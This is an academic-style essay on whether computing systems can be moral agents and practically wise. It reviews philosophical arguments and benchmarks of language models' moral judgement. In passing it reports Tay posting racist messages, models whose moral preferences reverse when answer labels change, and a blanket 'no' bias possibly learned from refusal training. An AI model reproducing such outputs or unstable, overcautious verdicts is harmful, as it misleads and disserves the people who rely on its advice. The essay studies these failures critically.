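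Miles Coleman, in *Influential Machines*, describes machines that communicate as "lively (but not alive)". One of his examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter in 2016 after two days because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft had not intended this, and Tay's designers had not built those opinions into it the way the makers of a spellchecker build in their own ideas about swearing. Coleman still thinks it would be silly to demand an apology from a machine that cannot think or feel.

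Coleman argues that the designers are subject to moral luck, meaning that they earn praise or blame for things they did not control. The same design might produce a chatbot that helps people with depression or one that repeats the language of trolls, depending on who talks to it. He concludes that designers who take this risk should build machines that argue against hate speech rather than merely avoid it. The term "luck" may understate the designers' responsibility, because anyone who releases a chatbot that learns from strangers can guess that some of them will teach it hateful language. But Coleman does show that we can hold designers responsible for what a machine does even when nobody intended it.

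### Effects and answerability

The main objection to these views is that they answer a different question. People who ask whether a machine could be a moral agent usually want to know whether it could be accountable for what it does, and showing that it has effects doesn't settle that. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Kenneth Himma argues that a moral agent is by definition accountable under moral standards. Brey (2014) offers the term "moral factor" for artefacts that influence moral outcomes. With that term, we could say nearly everything Floridi and Sanders want to say about a spam filter without calling it an agent.

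Suppose the ward's assistant gives the son the wrong visiting day, and he arrives after his father's death. Floridi and Sanders would call the assistant accountable, meaning only that it was the source of the harm. Floridi suggests that people could respond by repairing, disconnecting or deleting such a system. The son would probably want someone to explain what happened and to be sorry.

Floridi replies that morality involves more than responsibility. People praise search-and-rescue dogs for saving lives, although the dogs think it is a game. Parents correct small children who are not yet responsible for what they do. Oedipus killed his father without knowing who he was, so he was the source of an evil he was not to blame for. These examples show that we can evaluate what someone or something does without holding them responsible. They do not show that a dog is a moral agent in Himma's sense,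 and Brey's term would fit the dog just as well.

Another advantage of his view, according to Floridi, is that people could stop looking for a responsible individual every time something goes wrong. Sometimes there is no such individual, for example when several teams have built a program from other companies' components. But a company that had done too little testing could use the same argument to avoid blame. Floridi does say that those who create artificial agents have responsibilities too.

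Symons and Abumusab offer a better reply. They argue that agency has several dimensions, which come in degrees and can be studied separately, and they reject any single test that divides agents from everything else. Philosophers who dismiss machine agency as a confusion are usually thinking of normal adults, while technologists tend to deny that human agency is special. Symons and Abumusab think both views make it harder to see what chatbots do. A chatbot can respond to social norms and change people's relationships without having an adult's capacities or moral standing.

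Symons and Abumusab's examples include CarynAI, a chatbot version of an online celebrity, which sold romantic companionship for a dollar a minute and had about 1,000 customers in May 2023. Even if every customer understood and agreed to the arrangement, many such services together could change what people expect from a partner. To judge that risk, we need to know how the chatbot acts on people, not whether anyone could put it on trial. They also distrust gut feelings about what counts as an agent, because companies have reasons to build products that exploit those feelings. This is a further problem for Coeckelbergh's reliance on appearances.

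This answers the objection as long as people say which dimension they mean. The ward's assistant, for example, might be highly adaptive but not answerable at all. But some dimensions may be harder to separate than others. If McDowell is right about the nurse, her acting for a reason is closely connected to her ability to give the sister that reason. Someone who agrees with him may doubt that a system that can never answer for anything acts for reasons at all.

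### Where this leaves the world argument

Someone can accept the argument that practical wisdom needs a human world and still hold that chatbots are agents, because the argument concludes only that no computing system could have practical wisdom. John Symons comes close to holding both views. He wrote a paper with Groff that denies practical wisdom to machines and another with Abumusab that treats chatbots as social agents. To show that no computing system could be a moral agent, defenders of the argument have to add the premise that moral agents need practical wisdom, which Floridi and Sanders reject.

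They are right that moral agency doesn't require practical wisdom, and we don't need levels of abstraction to see why. The nice teenager who insists on watering the geraniums lacks practical wisdom, but he can make promises and deserve blame for breaking them. His case is weaker evidence that machines can be moral agents than it might seem, because he has grown up in the human world. A defender of the world argument could say that moral agency requires a place in that world even if it doesn't require wisdom.

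Functionalists such as Tollon also have a reason to reject the third step, which says that engagement in the human world is neither a computation nor the product of one. They hold that anything that did what engagement does would be engagement, however it came about. Floridi's view bears on the fourth step, because he counts companies as artificial agents, and a company is not simply a computing system. But companies are made up of people who live in the human world, so companies are poor evidence that something outside it could be a moral agent.

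These writers give little reason to doubt the second step, that only someone engaged in the human world can see what a situation calls for. Floridi and Sanders even depend on such people, because someone has to decide how many mistakes are too many for a machine that writes to the families of dying patients.

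## Whether moral judgement can be put into rules or learned from examples

If people could write down every standard by which they judge conduct, a machine could apply those standards without living among people. Aristotle gives a reason to doubt that they could in his discussion of equity in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book V, chapter 10). A law has to be general, but conduct varies too much for any general wording to be right every time. Legislators therefore write for the usual case, and when an unusual one comes up, the equitable judge decides it as the legislator would have if present. Aristotle compares the judge's standard to the lead rule that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

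Visiting hours on a palliative ward might end at eight. If a dying man's son arrived from the airport at a quarter past nine, a good nurse would let him in, because the people who wrote the rule didn't mean to keep him out.

John McDowell made this a general thesis in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). The thesis, which philosophers now call uncodifiability, is that no finite set of stated rules yields the right moral verdict in every case. Graff (2024) uses it to argue against artificial moral agents, and quotes McDowell's claim that however subtle the code, cases would turn up "in which a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

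### A promise and its exceptions

Suppose the nurse has promised the man to bring him any letter from his son the moment it arrives. A programmer starts with the rule "Keep your promises" and repairs it whenever she reports a problem:

1. The letter comes at three in the morning, when he has just fallen asleep after a bad night. The programmer adds "unless a short delay would spare the person suffering".
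2. Another day it comes at noon, while he is in pain. The new exception tells her to wait, but by evening he may no longer be lucid. The programmer adds "unless the delay might cost him the chance to read it".
3. He tells her not to bother with the letter. A person can release someone from a promise, so the programmer adds that too. But he said it just after a dose of morphine, and the exception now needs a clause about clear-headedness.
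4. The son has written on the envelope, "Please keep this until I get there on Friday." A third person's wishes don't normally cancel a promise, but these are the son's, and the promise was about him. Then again, the father may not live until Friday.

Ending the list of exceptions with "unless there is a good reason not to" would cover every case, but only someone who can already recognise a good reason could apply it. Groff and Symons make the same point when they say that the rule for acting wisely is short: do what the practically wise person would do. Rules written in plain descriptive terms keep running into new exceptions, and using terms like "good reason" to avoid this leaves the judgement to whoever applies the rule.

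Four failed repairs don't prove that no list could be complete. Martha Nussbaum offers a deeper reason to think none could be, which Graff adopts. Rules can mention only features that might recur, but what we owe a friend depends partly on a shared history that could not recur. Her argument isn't decisive, because a unique history may still consist of familiar kinds of event, as a new sentence consists of familiar words. The experience of lawyers is better evidence, since they have drafted legal codes for centuries and still need judges.

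### Codifiable and computable

Moral judgement is codifiable if rules stated in moral terms, such as promise, harm and consent, settle every case. It is computable if a definite procedure, stated in any terms, leads from a description of each case to the right verdict. McDowell denies that moral judgement is codifiable, but even if he is right, it could still be computable.

Most people recognise a cousin's face at once but could not write rules for doing so. A phone can recognise the face too, using a neural network that turns the picture into numbers, multiplies them by stored weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. This is a definite procedure, but it contains no written rule about features such as noses. A network could produce verdicts about promises in the same way. Graff reports a small 2006 experiment in which Marcello Guarini trained a network on the moral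 intuitions of 60 college students, after which it classified new examples with some accuracy. The network fell far short of wisdom, but it produced its verdicts without stated moral rules.

The weights are, in a sense, a very long rule. But if they count as one, the promise example no longer supports the claim that moral judgement can't be codified, because the programmer tried only rules that a person could state and follow.

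The uncodifiability of moral judgement counts against machines whose designers write their moral rules. Graff imagines a healthcare robot whose patient refuses his medicine. Whether it should alert his family depends on how clearly he is thinking and how overbearing they are. A programmer could write "if the family is appropriately concerned", but would then need rules for appropriate concern, which people show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and much else. Graff finds the same weakness in GenEth, a program by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson that learns its rules from cases, because people have to tell it which duties are at stake and how strongly.

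### How examples can mislead

Graff also doubts that machines that learn from examples could reliably do the right thing, leaving aside whether they could be full moral agents. His argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a pupil learning to add two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both his rule and ours. A second rule explaining how to read the first would not help, because he could misread that too.

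People nevertheless apply rules and examples in the same way, and Wittgenstein traced this to a shared form of life, the common ways of acting and reacting that teaching relies on. A child who hears "How would you feel if she did that to you?" can already follow a pointing finger, hear anger in a voice and imagine being hurt. A network typically gets only a label for whether an act was wrong, or how wrong it was.

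In Graff's example, a robot learns to stop a forgetful patient from ordering food that contains gluten. But it may have learned only to react to things shaped like bread, in which case it would also stop him from buying a gluten-free loaf. Image classifiers do make mistakes of this sort. A change to an image that is too small for people to notice can switch a classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

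Graff accepts that a trained machine could, in principle, do the right thing as often as a good person, but he concludes that we could not know this in advance. We trust people partly because of the reasons they give and how they give them, and he thinks these signs mean something only among beings who share enough biology and upbringing. More training data would help less than it does with images, because moral situations include shared memories that are hard to record, and because society keeps changing.

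Testing can answer part of this worry. An experimenter could offer the robot a gluten-free loaf and a soup thickened with flour, and see whether it responds to the shape or the gluten. Nobody can test every feature this way, but hospitals can't do that with new nurses either. Lacking a form of life also need not stop a machine from going on as we do, since a pocket calculator has none and still writes 1002 after 1000 in Wittgenstein's example. This doesn't show that a machine could learn kindness, because engineers had a formula for addition and have none for kindness.

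When a language model goes wrong, people can now ask it to imagine the situation from someone else's point of view and get a reasoned reply, so Graff's claim that we cannot ask this of a network is out of date. Whether the reply is a sign of understanding depends partly on whether language alone can supply a form of life.

### What a learner has to assume

Mathematicians have studied the same problem without mentioning forms of life. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, by the Lund philosopher Jakob Stenseke, illustrates it with a weather forecast. If each of three days is either sunny or rainy, there are eight possible histories. Any method of forecasting gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three, and no days right in one. Averaged over all eight, it does no better than a coin toss. A learner can do better than chance only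 by assuming that some patterns are more likely than others.

With suitable assumptions, a learner may need surprisingly few examples. One standard result is

n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

where n is the number of examples, |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate we will tolerate, and δ is the risk we accept of ending up with a worse rule. Take a million candidates, one of them exactly right, with a tolerated error of 5 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent. The formula gives about 370 examples. It says nothing about how long the learner might take to find a rule that fits them, which can be impractically long.

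The guarantee also holds only if new cases come from the same source as the examples, and the gluten-free loaf does not. So the mathematics supports Graff's worry about a changing society. It also suggests a less mysterious account of how a form of life contributes to learning, which is that it provides starting assumptions about which cases are alike. Graff shows that a machine would need assumptions close to ours, but does not show that designers and training data could never supply them. But whoever supplies them has already answered part of the moral question. Stenseke quotes Karl Popper's remark that the architects of a learning machine must decide beforehand what it will treat as similar.

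### Where rules may be enough

Graff would still allow artificial moral agents in some restricted areas of public life, but only where people can list nearly all the features that could matter and say without exceptions how each one matters. He suggests looking for decisions that someone makes on behalf of a public body and that we don't want left to personal discretion. His example is disaster triage, where medical staff must divide scarce resources among many casualties. Most countries already use checklists or decision trees for this, partly because people think the outcome should not depend on one health worker's intuitions.

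Public decisions can still need discretion. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly because of innocent mistakes in their paperwork. Some parliamentarians and journalists partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms. Telling a parent who made a mistake from a dishonest one takes judgement that the rules left out.

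Graff treats his two tests as rough guides. He says that driving calls for discretion, but that we might still accept self-driving cars that sometimes choose wrongly if they save many lives. In restricted areas he prefers written rules, alone or combined with learning, to a system that has only learned from examples. That preference makes sense for triage, where relatives and courts may want to inspect the reasons for a decision.

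### Wisdom as a power

Groff and Symons think that practical wisdom rests on neither rules nor generalisation, and so no set of examples, however good, could teach it to a machine. They give the example of Paul Gauguin, who left his wife and children to paint in Tahiti. By a simple moral calculation, he did wrong, but some people excuse him because of his paintings and would probably blame him if he had painted badly. Groff and Symons think a wise person can weigh artistic against moral value in such a case, but a trained system could only rank them arbitrarily.

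They also expect trained systems to be conformist, because training pushes their outputs towards what is normal or probable in the data. The worry is reasonable for a machine that learns to predict the most common verdict. Such a machine would probably approve of slavery if it were trained on the opinions of a slave-owning society. Most people raised in such societies did too, but some came to object, often by appealing to other things their neighbours believed, and a machine would have to be able to do the same.

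Groff and Symons move too quickly from the limits of rules to the limits of computation. They say that no set of if-then conditions could identify the wise action in every situation (uncodifiability), and conclude that no "string of code" works as practical wisdom does, which is a claim about every possible program. To connect the two claims, they rely on their metaphysics of powers, in which the only regularity in practical wisdom is that the wise person reliably identifies the right thing to do. But an engineer would try to reproduce that same regularity, and Groff and Symons don't show that only the power they describe could produce it.

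They also say that practical wisdom is *by definition* something nobody can turn into a program. If so, a machine that made the same decisions as the nurse every evening for a year would still lack it. But then her good decisions would not be enough to show that she has it either.

### The halting problem

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* does argue about computation itself. It relies on Turing's result about the halting problem, which has a short proof:

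1. Suppose a program, H, could tell for every program and input whether the program would eventually stop.
2. A programmer could then write a program D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
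4. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

The paper applies this to a military drone that has learned three commitments: to destroy military targets, to minimise collateral damage and to respect international law. After the drone locks on to an airbase, civilians gather there, apparently as human shields. The drone must work out whether attacking is consistent with all three commitments, and if the calculation never ends, it will carry on and strike without having decided to. No "Moral Checking Machine" could determine with certainty whether the drone would reach a decision. The paper infers that machines like the drone cannot be moral agents, because a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time.

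Turing's proof doesn't support this inference. It rules out a single method for checking whether any given program will stop, but programmers can often prove that a particular program does. Many neural networks perform a fixed number of steps for every input, so they always stop. A programmer could also give the drone two seconds to reach a verdict and have it abort the strike otherwise. Aborting by default might not count as a moral decision, but a calculation that failed to end would no longer lead the drone to kill people.

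The comparison with people is weaker still. The paper claims that a human operator would always decide, even if only to carry on, but people sometimes freeze. The nurse might still be wondering whether to speak when the man dies. Turing's result applies to her thinking as much as to the drone's program, unless her thinking isn't computable. That would be an important difference between them, but someone would have to establish it separately. No human being would be a moral agent if moral agency required a guarantee of deciding in every circumstance.

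### The cost of working out what is best

A calculation that is certain to end may still take far too long. Stenseke asks how the amount of computation grows as a moral problem gets bigger. His simplest case is a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, who can consult an oracle that gives the value of any outcome. To choose one action out of ten, the consequentialist asks the oracle ten questions. But actions can be combined, and a combination may be better or worse than the sum of its parts. Telling the father the truth and ringing his sister might each do good, but doing both in one evening might exhaust him.

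Ten possible actions give 1,023 combinations, or 9,864,100 possible plans if order matters. Thirty actions give more than a billion combinations even ignoring order, and checking them at one per second would take about 34 years. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial, such as n² or n³. Here, the time needed to check every plan for n actions grows as 2ⁿ or faster.

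The problem is harder without the oracle, because exact reasoning about probable causes and effects is intractable in general, and so are many approximations to it. When an agent can see only part of its situation and must plan for an unlimited future, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case. Relying on rules doesn't remove the difficulty if the agent has to work out which rules would be best given how other people will respond. Even in a two-player game, nobody expects an efficient general method for finding the stable outcome that is best for the worse-off player.

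Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is fair for machines that must always find the best answer, but it concerns worst cases and exact solutions. Four possible actions can be combined in only 15 ways, or 64 if order matters, and anyone with experience rules out most of these without thinking.

He also applies the results to people. His "Moral Tractability Thesis" holds that human moral thinking is limited to what a mind can compute with realistic resources, and that a moral theory that requires more should change if it is meant to guide action. So his results give no reason to think that the nurse can do something a machine cannot, since both have to settle for an answer that is good enough.

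### Attempts at learned virtue

Some researchers have tried to build machines that learn in the way Aristotle thought practical wisdom needs. In 2017, Don Howard and Ioan Muntean proposed evolving virtuous machines. They would start with a population of neural networks, select those that handled moral problems best, and vary their weights, connections and ways of learning over many generations. They hoped to produce a small set of virtues, understood as dispositions, that could solve many problems.

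In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) objects that the search would be hopelessly large and that Howard and Muntean don't clearly explain what makes one network morally fitter than another. He adds that they report only fragmentary results, from networks that learned to spot anomalies in moral data.

Stenseke built a simpler system, a simulated world called BridgeWorld. It is a version of the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each pursue their own interest leave everyone worse off. In BridgeWorld, 100 agents live on a central island and cross bridges to four other islands to look for food, which grows on only one of the four at a time. An agent has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the water on each outward crossing. Agents can ask one another where the food is, call for rescue or beg for food.

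Stenseke gives each agent three virtues, courage, generosity and honesty, each represented by a number between −1 (too little) and +1 (too much). An agent attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than the strength of the current, which also varies between −1 and +1. A stronger current makes it more likely that both the rescuer and the agent being rescued drown. After an agent responds to another, the program adjusts the responder's relevant virtue according to what counts as flourishing for the responder. Some agents gain from selfish acts, some from praise and the avoidance of blame, and some from a mixture of selfish and selfless rewards. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of more successful agents with the same goals. New agents replace the dead, mostly with virtues averaged from two others.

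Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 simulated days. The table uses his scale, which is the average number of deaths per day divided by five.

| What the agents learn from | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.45 | – |
| Selfish rewards | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless rewards | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Selfish agents did worse than agents that learned nothing, with about 15 deaths a day compared with 12. The mixed rewards reduced deaths to about nine a day. Praise and blame helped only a little, because they encouraged agents to attempt reckless rescues and give away food they needed. Copying successful agents made the results worse when those agents were selfish.

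The simulation shows that simple dispositions, adjusted by feedback, can help a group cooperate, and that the result depends heavily on what the designer rewards. It can't show that the agents have learned to see what a situation calls for, because Stenseke decided in advance which virtue each situation involves. A call for help always concerns courage and a request for food always concerns generosity, so the virtues never conflict. He acknowledges this, and also that real life rarely offers a measure as clear as the death rate.

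The rules he chose determine even how much courage is best. On average, a rescue saves more lives than it loses whenever the current is below zero, so the group does best if every agent's courage is zero, midway between cowardice and recklessness. The nurse has to work out for herself whether the unopened letter is a matter of honesty, kindness or courage. To test whether a machine can do this, researchers need to give it cases that nobody has sorted in advance. They can now do so by describing the cases to a language model in ordinary words.

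## What tests of moral judgement in language models show

Anyone can now type the nurse's problem into a language model and get a recommendation. Whether a good recommendation counts against the world argument depends on the version of the argument. Sison and Redín think moral action requires a living will, and Groff and Symons define practical wisdom as something nobody can program. No test result could count for or against these views.

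Dreyfus's version of the argument does lead to predictions. If seeing what a situation calls for requires being engaged in the human world, a model should do well when a description already points out what matters, and badly when it has to pick that out from ordinary details. Its verdicts should also change with things that make no moral difference, such as which option comes first. If the argument is false, a good enough model should pick out what matters about as well as an experienced person does. It should keep its verdict when only the wording changes and revise it when the facts change.

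Researchers can measure a model's agreement with people, the quality of the reasons it states, or its conduct in real situations over time. So far they have mostly measured agreement. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 evaluation papers from 2020 to 2025 for *Beyond Verdicts*, and they criticise existing tests for focusing on whether models can match human judgements.

### Agreement with people

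Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, was an early attempt to learn moral judgement from a very large number of examples. They trained it on short descriptions of situations paired with people's judgements, much of it from Reddit. Users could ask it open or yes-or-no questions, or have it compare two actions. It ranked stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than stabbing someone "over a cheeseburger". This ranking is less impressive than it looks because, as Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) noted in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, the person with the cheeseburger might be the victim.

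Talat and colleagues objected mainly to treating the average judgement as the correct one. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported that a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox were very close on average, but anyone could check those guesses by weighing the ox. Moral judgements cannot be checked this way, and the majority can be wrong. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold hostile views of Roma. A model that fits its data well can be expected only to reproduce the opinions of the people who supplied the data. This is a good reason not to use Delphi as a moral authority. It also means that a high rate of agreement alone does not show practical wisdom, since a wise person sometimes disagrees with nearly everyone.

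*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' letters in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

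The raters may have been responding partly to how the advice was written. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to human ones on almost every measure. They also identified the computer's evaluations at a rate better than chance, so they could detect some difference in the writing. Undergraduates had written the human evaluations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. Appiah writes much better than most undergraduates, so style may matter less in his case. But GPT-4o's training text probably included years of his column, which is public.

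The public may also be unable to judge whether moral advice is wise. Hubert Dreyfus's videos of resuscitation suggested that beginners cannot tell who is good at a skill. If ethical skill is similar, 900 people recruited online can show that a model's advice is persuasive and welcome, but not that it is wise. Someone who rejects Dreyfus's comparison can take the result more seriously, since most of us have practice judging moral advice.

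### The quality of stated reasons

*MoReBench* (2025) judges models' answers against criteria written by experts. Chiu, Lee and colleagues assembled 1,000 scenarios, and 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy listed what a good answer to each should include or avoid. In one scenario, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user wonders whether to force themselves to eat it. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria and weighted them from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed each list. A language model then checked which criteria each answer met.

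The main results concern thinking traces, the working that a reasoning model writes out before its final reply. For some commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of the trace. On average, the 14 models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53 per cent of those about identifying what was relevant. They did worst at weighing considerations against one another, with 48 per cent. The text of *MoReBench* gives 41.5 per cent for weighing, but the scores it lists for the individual models average 47.9. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025.

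Weighing considerations is most of the nurse's difficulty, so a failing mark for it would be good evidence for the world argument. But 48 per cent does not seem to be a failing mark. To check the scoring, the researchers had experts write high-quality answers of about 500 words, and these averaged only 0.53 on a weighted scale where a perfect answer would score 1. Experts who argued for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55, which suggests that the method doesn't favour one verdict. *Notes on MoReBench* adds that the scoring separates bad reasoning from good but has trouble separating mediocre reasoning from good.

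The length of the reasoning also complicates the scores. In three of the model families, the smallest model tested scored highest, perhaps because smaller models write out more steps, which gives the marker more to credit. The stated reasons may also have little to do with the final advice. Even after the researchers adjusted for length, scores for the reasoning traces and the final replies correlated at only 0.47, which was not statistically significant with so few models.

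The experts wrote separate criteria for 150 scenarios to test whether models could reason within a given moral theory. Models averaged 65.9 per cent when asked to reason as Kantians and 64.8 per cent as utilitarians, but 58 per cent as Aristotelians. This is weak evidence about practical wisdom, because Aristotle never said that a wise person must be able to argue from his theory.

Tests of newer models have not made it much clearer how well language models reason about morality. *MORU*, a self-published benchmark of moral reasoning under uncertainty, gave GPT-5.2 the highest score of ten models, 84.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, 67.6. All ten were weak on intellectual humility. These figures cannot be compared with those from *MoReBench*, because the two tests score different things. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* argues that benchmarks across the field each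 define moral competence in their own way and reach different conclusions about what models can do.

The cases may make the task too easy. The scenarios in *MoReBench* average 195 words, and their writers had already chosen which facts to include. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise existing tests for relying on prepackaged scenarios that mark the moral features. A 195-word version of the nurse's problem would have to mention that the man asked about the letter on Monday and has not asked since. The nurse had to notice this during three weeks in which he also stopped doing the crossword and complained about the soup.

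### Verdicts that change with the wording

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. Kazuhiro Takemoto later put similar cases to language models and found that most of them, like most people, preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) checked these results. Using Llama 2, a small model that Meta released in 2023, the researchers reproduced Takemoto's figures from 50,000 cases, then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". After the change, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

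Some of the invalid answers were refusals to choose because people would die either way, which Oh and Demberg considered a good response in principle. The models they tested were also accurate in cases without a dilemma. Still, a preference that reverses when a label changes is hardly a moral preference, and small changes to the wording could easily disturb such preferences in every model they tested.

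OpenAI's later models look steadier in some respects. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) found that most of the GPT-4o family made similar judgements to one another. But they favoured law-abiding pedestrians about twice as strongly as people do, and favoured the young less strongly than people do. Agreement between related models doesn't show that any of them would give the same verdict if someone reworded the question.

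Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested rewording with more realistic cases in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They compared models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where following a moral rule conflicted with producing the best outcome, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, showing a stronger omission bias than the people. A second study with 490 participants found the omission bias again. In that study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when rephrasing the question made "no" recommend the opposite action.

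A model with this bias might answer "no" when asked whether the nurse should tell the man tonight, and "no" again when asked whether she should keep the news from him tonight. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* reports that people's answers stayed fairly stable across logically equivalent versions of a question, and that the models showed both biases again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

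Dreyfus's version predicts these results, and they are the best evidence for it from tests of language models. But they come mostly from models that companies have since replaced, and they may reflect how developers trained those models rather than what computation can do. A model trained to refuse risky requests might learn to prefer "no" in general. If so, different training might remove the bias, as the exception of GPT-4o suggests.

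Framing also affects people's moral judgements. Many accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. *A moral Turing test* (2026) found that two older OpenAI models reproduced this pattern. It is unclear whether this counts against the models, because philosophers still disagree about whether pushing someone is worse.

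### Training for judgement

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, including how it wants them to make moral decisions. The company uses it in training. An earlier version was a list of separate principles. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that it now thinks models need to understand the reasons for what it asks of them in order to exercise good judgement in new situations.

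The constitution accepts that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder for a manipulative user to get round. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". By good values it means real care for others and the practical wisdom to act on it skilfully. Askell and colleagues give an example of how a rule can do harm. A model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn in general to protect itself rather than help. They also say they are less interested in ethical theorising than in whether the model knows how to be ethical in a specific context.

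Lawfare describes this as Aristotle's phronesis, and some of the guidance would suit the palliative ward. The model should not tell even white lies or use technically true statements to create a false impression, but it has only a weak duty to volunteer information. When someone has a difficult diagnosis, the model may need to find out gently how much they want to know. By this standard, a system could point out to the father that his son hasn't sent the letter back, but only if the remark did not give him more hope than the facts justified.

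In other respects, the constitution differs from Aristotle's practical wisdom. It tells the model to prioritise not undermining human oversight, even over its own ethical judgement, because training might have given it bad values without anyone noticing. A student nurse works under a similar restriction. A more interesting difference is that the constitution describes the model's decisions as more like policies than individual choices. Many people with different needs may send a model the same message, so the constitution suggests imagining 1,000 of them and choosing the best reply to them all, whereas the nurse has to find the right words for one man. A model that knew more about the person it was addressing would have fewer possible people to allow for, so this difference is at least partly contingent.

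The document states an aim and is not evidence that Anthropic has achieved it. Askell and colleagues say that Claude's behaviour might not always match the ideals they describe. To find out whether it does, we have to observe Claude, just as we would judge a nursing school's promise to produce wise nurses by watching the people it trains.

### Conduct over time

Aristotle defined practical wisdom as a capacity to act, so conduct over time is the most relevant thing to measure. If McDowell is right that the nurse could explain why tonight is the time to speak, stated reasons matter more than agreement with people, which isn't required. But stated reasons are not enough, because a person who explains well what she ought to do and then doesn't do it is not practically wise.

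Even people's written answers are an uncertain guide to how they will act. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently when reading them as text than when acting in virtual reality. A model that recommends telling the father gently might still send him a blunt update at midnight if the hospital put it in charge of messages to families.

None of the tests described above followed a model through weeks of dealing with the same people, so these tests cover conduct much less thoroughly than agreement or reasons. Conduct is also harder to test, because researchers would need patients and families who agreed to take part, and someone to judge the model's decisions without a list of correct answers. They would also need to watch for things the model failed to do, such as asking the father whether he still wanted to hear from his son.

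### Imitation or possession

Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, accepts the good scores as evidence of good moral reasoning. Falk's *Should we take moral advice from AIs?* quotes him as saying that language models reason about morality far better than the average person, because a person can learn from only so many books and social experiences. A sceptic can explain the same scores as imitation. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use in their training data. Since people have written a great deal of sensible moral advice, a model could repeat it without making any moral judgement.

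In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues proposed a way to make this disagreement testable. They distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them *because of* morally relevant considerations). They call the difficulty of telling competence from a good imitation the facsimile problem, and recommend adversarial tests designed to make a model fail if it is only imitating. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives the allocation of organ transplants as a decision for which the difference would matter. A model that had only learned what good decisions usually sound like could do well for months and then fail on an unusual patient.

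The proposal is useful because imitation and judgement are not complete opposites. The nurse also learned much of what she knows by copying older colleagues. She differs from a parrot because she can respond correctly when a case differs in a way that matters. This competence still might not satisfy Sison and Redín, but it is close to what Dreyfus thought a detached system would lack.

Researchers could test a model's moral judgement with long, realistic ward records that did not mark which details were important. They would ask experienced nurses and the model what to do next, then repeat the question with altered copies. One copy might change the patient's name and the order of two unrelated notes. Another might add a line in which the patient, half asleep, calls the night porter by his son's name. The records should include cases in which the most common advice would be wrong, so that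 a model could not do well just by repeating it.

If the model changed its recommendations in response to the same details as the nurses, and about as reliably, the imitation reading would be hard to defend. A sceptic would have to say that the model was imitating the nurses' ability to tell what matters, and it is not clear how that differs from having the ability. The world argument would gain support if models matched the nurses on short summaries but still did worse on the full ward records, even as they improved at finding relevant facts in equally long legal or engineering files. Poor results on the ward records alone would not support it, because the models might just be bad at using long documents.

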